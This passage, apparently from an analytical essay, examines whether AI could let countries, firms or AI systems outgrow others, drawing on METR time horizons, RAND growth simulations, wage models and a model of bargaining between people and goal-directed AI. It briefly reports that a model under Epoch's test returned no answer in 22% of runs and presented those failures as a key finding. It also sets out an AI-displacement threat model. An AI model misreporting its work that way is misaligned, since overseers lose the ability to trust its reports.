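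Copying is a bigger obstacle to keeping a lead. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Forethought points out that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any system they can buy access to, and take apart chips and robots to learn how they work.

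Companies in the leading country would also have good reason to spread the technology. AI can do a lot of mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn more by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories than by waiting for American factories to expand. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. The essay concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an American-led bloc that extended its controls on chip exports.

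But copying may be too slow to matter. If AI researchers in one country work 100 times faster than people, that country's latest product will be obsolete by the time foreign engineers, working at human speed, have taken it apart and understood it. Secrets might also leak less when the researchers are AI systems, because fewer people would know them.

This reply assumes that the followers have no comparable AI. If their AI is almost as good, their copying speeds up too, and they can start by studying the finished product. By the lag formula, a follower keeps its relative size only if its lag shrinks as fast as growth rises. If growth rose from 2% to 100% a year, a five-year lag would have to fall to about five weeks. A follower's chance of managing that depends mainly on whether it could buy or build AI near the frontier, and much less on how good its spies were.

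Even if a country pulls ahead, the gains may not go to its citizens. Forethought suggests that a single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit from those German robots, whereas competing AI companies might leave most of it to the German manufacturers. Germany could also tax what its factories produce. A country's share of world output is therefore a poor guide to who owns the income, and an even worse guide to how a winning country divides that income among its people.

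The gains would be most concentrated if one company outgrew the rest of the world, which the essay considers possible but unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month to pass that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after AI matches humans would be closer to a year, although he later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI had first improved its own software dramatically. Governments would also have obvious reasons to intervene.

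### When a head start turns into a growth advantage

Whether a head start fades or feeds on itself depends on how strongly each kind of lead supports the others. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this for a leading bloc and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, much like the log-odds used earlier. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the quality gap plus the deployment gap, where deployment means how widely a bloc uses AI. Once the initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

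yearly change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

The constant λx is negative if followers copy the leader's AI faster than the leader can build on it, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. In Sytsma's simulations, λz is always negative because followers gradually adopt AI too. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much AI use rises as AI improves.

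If each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own (λx = λz = −0.2), the leader can still pull away when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, which is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the gaps shrink by 10% a year, and a leader that starts out twice as rich is only 10% richer after 20 years. With both at 0.3, the gaps grow by 10% a year, and the leader's growth advantage increases with its lead. After 20 years, the same leader is about 167 times as rich. Both results assume that the initial lead is half quality and half deployment.

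A shortage of hardware slows deployment but doesn't guarantee that the follower catches up, because a richer leader can buy more chips and data centres, use more AI, learn more from using it and become richer still. Slow investment mostly delays the shift of wealth to the leader.

Nobody knows the values of these constants, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing them at random from wide ranges. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Reaching that ratio requires an average growth advantage of about 23% a year.

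| Length of initial head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Overall, the leader became 100 times richer in about half of the runs. The system tended back towards equality in 21%, and this share hardly depended on the length of the head start. In the remaining 28%, the system was so weakly unstable that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

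The figure of one half depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that this will happen. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, which means that a lead in AI quality widened itself by assumption. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that ended with a 100-fold gap. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx ended with such a gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a positive λx would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13%, if the other ranges were right.

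The top of the range for λx is also doubtful. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for AI quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives a growth advantage of about 0.5 a year. But the model uses this number as the rate at which the gap compounds, so the advantage itself grows as the gap widens. This is a much stronger assumption. If AI starts out 2.7 times better in the leading bloc, a constant advantage of 0.5 makes it about 400 times better after ten years, while the model makes it better by a factor with 65 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but not without limit.

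Whether λx is positive or negative also affects how well a follower can limit the leader's advantage. In another set of simulations, the follower began to restrict the leader's progress and access to hardware once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 6% of runs when λx was positive, but in 68% when it was negative. Runs with a positive λx also reached a 100-fold gap sooner, after about ten years on average.

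Each bloc in the model is a single economy, so the results don't show who inside the leading bloc becomes rich. AI in the model can replace human labour perfectly, and as it does, income that once went to workers goes to the AI's owners. Sytsma notes that people would then depend on owning capital or on redistribution. Even if a bloc became 100 times richer than its rival, most of its citizens could own very little of that wealth.

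### What a delay costs poorer countries

Poorer countries can lose much of their potential income even if having a lead does not help a country extend it. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) assumes that the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China get the same boost from AI as people in rich countries, but ten years later. In its model, growth in the leading economies rises to 18% a year as machines take over all tasks during a 15-year period. After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been if the boost had arrived everywhere at once.

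The size of this loss depends on the length of the lag and the amount of extra growth missed. If ordinary growth is about 2% a year, ten years without the additional 16 percentage points leaves income at about a fifth (e^-1.6) of what it would otherwise have been. Nobody in the model becomes poorer than today, but they gain less than they would have without the lag. Coefficient Giving values each year of delay avoided at $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

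The delay is plausible because machines have to be cheaper than the workers they replace. In the essay's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but loses money in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. Borrowing also costs more in poor countries, and reliable electricity is harder to get. If machines cost ten times as much relative to workers in one country as in another, and their cost halves every three years, the first country automates about ten years after the second.

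Past technologies suggest a lag of roughly ten years. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. The estimate depends far more on its assumptions about growth. Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. If it added 0.5 points, a ten-year lag would cost poorer countries just 5% of their income. Coefficient Giving also concedes that the problem would be much smaller if AI could automate mental work but not physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in physical goods.

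The rich countries in this model are ahead only by a fixed length of time, so the fivefold loss lasts while growth stays high and disappears if the boost fades. Poorer countries could also catch up while growth stays high if they needed only ideas that they could copy for free. According to the essay, this is doubtful because much of the gain from AI would come through expensive machines.

But history gives reason to worry that the lag would not stay fixed. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. To open that gap, Britain's income per person had to grow only 0.7% a year faster on average, for more than two centuries. If poor countries never fully automated, or grew more slowly even after they had, the model's temporary delay would become a permanent growth disadvantage and their share would keep falling.

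The calculation compares average incomes, so it doesn't show who in the rich countries would benefit. When machines do most of the work, the income goes mainly to their owners, some of whom could live abroad. A saver in Mali who owned shares in foreign AI companies would gain from their growth even while Mali's economy fell behind. But people need savings to buy shares, and average income in these poorer countries is about $4,200 a year.

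## How large and how lasting current advantages are

Models of wealth and national growth assume that one side has an advantage. Checking whether anyone has such an advantage today, and whether it lasts, requires distinguishing growth advantages from lags and levels. A level is what one side can do at a given date, such as finishing 46% of a set of tasks. A lag is how far one side trails the other in time. Only a growth advantage, meaning a faster growth rate, keeps changing each side's share, and very few published figures on AI measure one.

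Even a perfect controlled trial of workers with and without AI would measure only the size of the productivity gain, not whether that gain grows over time. Suppose the trial found that AI lets people get 25% more done. If one of two equal firms adopted AI and the other never did, the first firm's share of their combined output would rise to 56% and stay there. The gain would become a growth advantage only if the firm's tools kept improving faster than its rival's, or if the firm reinvested the extra profit to grow faster every year.

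### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

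Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a continuous growth rate of about 19% a month, or a tenfold increase each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so progress on this measure has sped up.

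The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One reason is that, as of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

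A doubling of AI's time horizon may also represent a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

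The length of tasks that AI can handle, its time horizon, is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 19% a month. That rate isn't AI's growth advantage over people, even though people's own abilities are hardly changing, because the competition is for income and customers. A system that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't earn twice as much or win twice as many customers, and it might earn nothing extra if the people paying for the work don't trust the results.

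### How much of this carries over to ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers a computer can check. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, because its human testers knew as little about each project as a new hire would.

OpenAI staff give real research tasks to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that the mix of tasks changed. Some of the rise may have come from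 staff getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents.

These are levels too, and they put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own work at somewhat under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September. That was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures reduces the gap, but only to 33 and 41 times.

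Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The growth rate matters more for displacement than the gap in levels, since fast growth soon makes up for a low start. However, some tasks that staff delegate may be impossible for anyone. If 15% were, an agent would have to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would stay short however much it improved. The data also provide little evidence about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic has released less detail about its own use of AI and might be further ahead.

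Other tests of ordinary work show a similar shortfall. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley benchmark on which agents completed about a quarter of the tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. One model set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

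In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task from Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A company comparing them on benchmarks alone would miss most of this difference, because the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

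AI does worst at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save human time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the person must do the whole task after a failed attempt, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time cuts the average human time to 2.8 hours, a saving of 6%. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Doubling the success rate makes the saving almost five times larger because the first improvements only offset the time spent on briefing and checking.

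Something similar happens again near the top, where checking becomes unnecessary and the saving approaches 100%. Epoch has already dropped one chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So as capability rises steadily, its economic effect may be small for years and then large within months, which makes today's effect a poor guide to later ones.

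### Whether the leaders are speeding themselves up

The results of Sytsma's simulations of a leading bloc and a follower depended mostly on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. The best direct evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

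In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the assessment as a sign that AI could be less than a year from improving itself without people, partly because METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the short horizons inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be partly right, since agents might greatly speed up the well-defined parts of research while people still choose what to try. OpenAI's staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

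The 1.9 figure is relative to Anthropic's own past, so it measures acceleration, not a growth advantage over rivals. If its rivals sped up by the same factor, equal growth rates would stay equal, and any existing difference in growth rates would nearly double. To measure Anthropic's advantage, METR would need the same data from several developers over the same months.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of headcount. If the trade breaks even at that point, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, or two thirds more per person. This is an opinion about the level of productivity from people who work at a company that sells agents. They also compared having agents with having none, so the figure doesn't measure an advantage over a rival developer that has its own agents.

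### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to observe are developers of open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first reached its score on a common index to when the open-weight model became available.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
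|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. On 3 December 2026 it was 93 days for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Since 2024, the best open-weight models have been roughly two to six months behind when released, with no clear trend in five data points.

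The lag also varies by skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Developers may reach a given score privately long before they release anything, so a follower's lag behind the leader's unreleased models could be longer than any of these estimates.

A stable lag leaves the follower further behind in capability when the leader is improving faster. The table shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon would be than the follower's, assuming the lag is the same on METR's tasks as on Raschka's index.

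| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 93 days | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 177 days | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 |

The middle column shows the present rate of progress. If that rate doubled again, a follower three months behind would have to cut its lag to about six weeks to keep the same relative position.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. Open models' horizon therefore grows 17.8% a month and closed models' 12.6%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Open models were 4.4 months behind, which makes the closed models' horizon 1.74 times as long. At those rates, open models would close the gap in about 11 months.

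But if we replace Mozilla's 5.5-month doubling time for the leaders with Kinniment and colleagues' newer figure of 3.6 months, the leaders grow faster instead, by 1.5 points a month, and their lead in task length doubles about every four years. The two doubling times, 3.9 and 3.6 months, differ by less than 10%, and ErnestScribbler's corrections can move such an estimate by that much. Mozilla also describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's, and the two organisations covered different models and tasks. So we know the size of the lag fairly well, but not whether it is widening or narrowing.

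All of this concerns model quality, which is the easiest part of the lead to copy. It suggests that a developer's advantage over other developers is short-lived unless the developer keeps gaining new advantages. AI's advantage over unaided people may last longer, because people can't copy what makes a model fast or cheap except by using the model.

### How quickly others put AI to use

After downloading a good model, a firm still has to turn it into a working product. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Large companies did better than small ones at getting closed models into production, while size made little difference for open models. Mozilla therefore attributes the gap to a lack of tools more than a lack of money.

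When asked what held them back, 27% of developers surveyed named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal concerns, and 17% poor performance by the model. Computing costs came up about as often in South Asia (28%) as in North America (26%), which is some evidence against a large gap between regions. But developers in South Asia were nearly twice as likely as those in Western Europe and Israel to say they lacked specialised support (31% against 17%). The survey also covers only people who already build software with AI, so it misses the firms that can't afford to start, which a growing adoption gap would leave behind.

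Few employers could match what the heaviest users spend on agents. OpenAI values its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day. If such spending pays for itself, rich developers can use their wealth to improve faster, as in the loop between income and deployment in Sytsma's model.

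Falling prices let others afford today's AI capabilities after a delay. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. In Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months. At that pace, the price falls by two thirds each year, and work that costs $600,000 today would cost $60,000 in a little over two years. By then the leaders would be paying for something better, so those who waited would still be behind. Prices also may not keep falling smoothly, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled one of its prices in August 2026.

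For displacement, the important comparison is between firms that adopted AI early and similar firms that adopted it late. If the late adopters reach the same productivity two years later, the early adopters' lead was temporary. But the early adopters might keep growing faster if they used those two years to gather data, train staff and buy out competitors. The lags of open-weight models don't show which outcome is more likely, because they describe the suppliers of AI rather than the businesses that use it.

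### Shares that have already moved

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could be biased in either direction.

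The two measurements of this share are consistent with either a constant growth advantage or a steady movement of work from people to AI, like the one-way migration in the neutral models. With a constant growth advantage, the share's log-odds rose by about 0.59 a month, or 3.5 over the six months, and Claude would have led half the work by the end of October. With steady migration, about 4.7% of the remaining human-led work moved to AI each month, and Claude would reach half in April 2027.

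Either way, what moved is the work and not the ownership. Anthropic's staff still set the goals, and the company owns the results.

Mozilla's report also contains something close to a true growth advantage, though it is between two AI suppliers rather than between AI and people. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. In roughly a year, the requests it sent to DeepSeek grew 12.6-fold and those it sent to Google grew threefold. The ratio of DeepSeek's requests to Google's therefore rose about fourfold, and in August 2026 DeepSeek took first place from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. The supplier with the cheaper, downloadable models took share from a larger rival, as we would expect if copying works. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers can switch supplier easily, so shares elsewhere probably move more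 slowly.

National statistics are harder to interpret. If the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, fell from 60% to 55% over ten years, its log-odds would fall by about 0.02 a year, as they would if capital income grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than labour income. But such a fall could have causes other than AI, and it would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who are also people. Faster productivity growth across the whole economy is even weaker evidence, because anything that raises everyone's growth rate equally cancels out of the odds. A drop in hiring for jobs that AI can do would be more relevant, but a gap in employment is again a level, and it would have to keep widening to be evidence of a persistent advantage.

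The first two premises require a lasting difference in how fast the holdings of AI-augmented actors and everyone else grow. No dataset now measures this difference, but collecting one is feasible. Suppose the yearly growth of individual firms varies by about 20 percentage points through luck. With 500 AI-using firms and 500 others, the typical error in the difference between their average growth rates would be about 1.3 points after one year and 0.6 points after five. An advantage of 2% a year would be easy to miss after one year and fairly clear after five.

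Such a study would have to record firms' assets as well as their sales, and keep bankrupt firms in the sample. It would also need records from before the firms adopted AI, since early adopters of new tools may already have been growing faster.

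## Whether people keep a share because AI still needs them

A lasting growth advantage might still leave people with a share of the economy if AI systems, or their owners, continue to need something from everyone else. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the economics writer Noah Smith. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work.

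### Why people might keep their jobs

The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work for which they give up the least. A venture capitalist who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend making deals. Just as her time is limited, so is compute, the computing power that every AI system needs and people don't.

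In Smith's example, the same compute can power either an AI doctor for an appointment worth $1,000 or an AI engineer whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 between them. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere. It therefore pays to hire the human doctor unless they can earn more than $1,200 elsewhere, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

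Smith thinks this holds no matter how abundant AI becomes, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on the things AI does best. Using AI for anything else would therefore stay expensive.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do but, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, not that there will be enough jobs or that they will pay enough to live on. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of their current wages.

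Smith also describes an exception. Compute limits only AI, but AI and people both need energy. If companies could make more compute just by using more energy, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Something similar has happened with the Colorado River, where farming companies use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

In 2024 Smith considered this outcome unlikely, because governments would probably intervene and because chip factories, whose cost doubles every four years, seemed to limit compute more than energy did. Smith reposted the essay in 2026 and put the exception first, calling AI's use of land and energy the real economic danger and supporting some kind of limit on data centres. The argument therefore depends on whether AI's gains are rival. It fails if AI runs short of things people need to live, rather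 than things only AI uses.

### What sets wages when AI can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) calculates where wages would settle in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute. In its model, once AI does all the work that growth depends on, no worker can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

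In Smith's example, an AI doctor's appointment is worth five times as much as a human doctor's, so AI could produce the same value as the human with a fifth of the compute. If the compute for an AI appointment costs $2,000, replacing the human costs $400. That is more than the $200 the human's appointment is worth, so AI doesn't undercut the human. If the price of that compute falls to $500, the human can charge at most $100, and if it falls to $5, at most $1.

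A lot depends on the price of compute. Smith expects it to keep rising as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model, it settles at a constant level, because once compute can expand every essential kind of work, each extra unit adds the same amount of output. Wages then stop growing, while output grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises wages too, but output grows faster. In both versions, if the population is constant, income from compute grows faster than wages, and the difference equals the growth rate of compute.

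By Restrepo's rough figures, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and the world's computers can perform about 10^21. If replacing a person's work takes as much compute as a brain provides, eight billion people are equivalent to 80,000 to 8 million times the world's current compute. Compute would need to double 16 to 23 times to match them. After seven more doublings, wages would be less than 1% of total income.

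Restrepo still expects workers as a group to earn more than they did before automation. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. The argument fails if they have to buy land or energy at prices that AI has bid up, which is Smith's exception again. Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still end up earning less than before.

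Replying to the paper in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it compares full automation with no automation. Workers already benefit from partial automation, so they could lose from the rest of the transition to full automation. Thompson and colleagues also expect the transition to be slow. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. According to Mozilla's figures, however, the price of a language model of a given quality has fallen faster than that.

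People can lose their high wages even while some tasks still require them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy where machines take over more tasks each year and workers crowd into the remaining ones. Eventually those tasks become so crowded that some people do better working alongside the machines, at a machine's rate of pay. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, measured by what each can produce, workers reach this point when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In one example, wages fall by about 85% as the share of automated tasks rises from 83% to 91%.

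Building more machines raises wages, because it makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Whether wages grow therefore depends on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run as long as the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18% a year.

| Yearly fall in the fraction of tasks only people can do | Long-run wage growth per year |
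|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | none, after a collapse |

Workers in the third row grow richer but still suffer displacement. Output grows by 18% a year and wages by only 6%, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. (The paper has labour's share rising to one in this case, which contradicts its own equations.)

Scarce natural resources make the outcome worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even if automation proceeds at only 1% a year. By year 25, people earn no more than machines.

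### Whether new jobs would keep appearing

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries without making workers redundant. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) explain that the economy kept creating new tasks that people do better than machines. When textile mills automated weaving, for example, demand grew for engineers, repairers and clerks. The United States added 50 million jobs over 35 years, and in a summary of the research, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) attribute about 60% of them to growth in new job titles.

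The model also contains a force that restores balance. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, so companies gain more from inventing new uses for labour and less from automating further. But if machines are cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, companies automate everything. Even when the economy reaches a new balance, labour's share may be lower than before.

The argument depends on whether people would be better than AI at the new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. They consider this the main difference between people and horses, since horses had no advantage in any of the tasks that appeared after the engine. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. For example, writing instructions for an AI system was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging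 whether to try again. An AI that could do each of these could do the job as soon as the job existed. Past job creation is good evidence about machines that could do only some of what people do, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do all of it.

### How much people could get in a bargain

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what people could get from AI systems that need them but don't care about them. Its model divides a fixed stock of resources between people and AI, and treats each side as a single party that wants more for its own purposes. The model applies even if AI systems aren't conscious, as long as they act as if they have goals.

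Before AI, people have all the resources. AI then makes each unit of resources in human hands more productive, so people need fewer units to be as well off as they were:

share people need = 1 / productivity multiple

If AI makes resources in human hands ten times as productive, people need 10% of them.

What AI will accept depends on its independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human contributions. Suppose AI could produce 100 units if it had all the resources and full human cooperation, and its independence is 60%. Without people, it produces 60. If it leaves 30% of the resources to people in return for their help, it produces 70, so it gains from the deal. It gains from any deal that leaves people less than 40%, and people are better off than before AI if they get more than 10%. Such a deal exists only while:

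independence < 1 − share people need

| Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need | Exchange can protect people until independence reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 33% | 67% |
| 10 times | 10% | 90% |
| 100 times | 1% | 99% |

In the third row, if independence rises to 95%, AI gives people at most 5% of the resources, equivalent to half what they had before AI.

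The condition protects people's standard of living but not their share of the total. If their resources become ten times as productive, their share can fall from 100% to 10% without making them worse off in the model, although this is already most of the way to displacement.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable AI is. An AI that was 1,000 times as capable would produce 100,000 units with full cooperation and 60,000 alone. Both figures grow by the same factor, so it would still gain from any deal that left people less than 40% of the output. Higher capability ends people's protection only if it also makes AI more independent of them. Measures of capability such as METR's time horizon are therefore incomplete evidence about how long people will have bargaining power. We would also need to know how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems use still depends on people.

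Equivalently, exchange can protect people as long as the productivity multiple times AI's remaining dependence (1 minus its independence) is greater than one, so it can't protect them once AI is fully independent. If dependence halves every five years, the productivity multiple must double every five years to compensate. The model also includes a minimum share that keeps human labour and institutions working. If this share is 5%, exchange stops protecting people once independence reaches 95%, however productive their resources are.

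People have a second kind of leverage if they can damage AI when negotiations fail. This kind does depend on how capable the AI is, because the ability to destroy 10 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that produces 100 but a trivial one to an AI that produces 10,000.

### Why a possible deal may not be the actual one

In Mohseni's model, how people and AI divide the gains from an agreement depends on what each side would have if negotiations failed and on its bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. Without an agreement, people might be worse off than before AI existed, because AI could outbid them for land and energy. An AI with enough bargaining power would offer people only slightly more than they would have without an agreement, or only enough to keep them working. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can therefore leave people worse off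 than if AI had never existed.

The 90% in the worked example is therefore an upper limit. Mohseni follows one hypothetical path, on which people need a third of the resources and AI gains independence and bargaining power together. Exchange could in principle protect people until AI's independence reached 67%, but on this path it stops protecting them at about 34%. Across more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of cases, but bargaining with an AI that didn't care about people produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

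People also compete with each other. Suppose AI can't run without electricians, but any of a million electricians could do the work. If one asks for a large part of what the AI gains, another can offer to do the job for slightly less. The price falls until each electrician gets only what they would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the work. Electricians could prevent this by forming a union that nobody could undercut. Competition between AI systems for human help can raise people's share, but not above 1 minus AI's independence.

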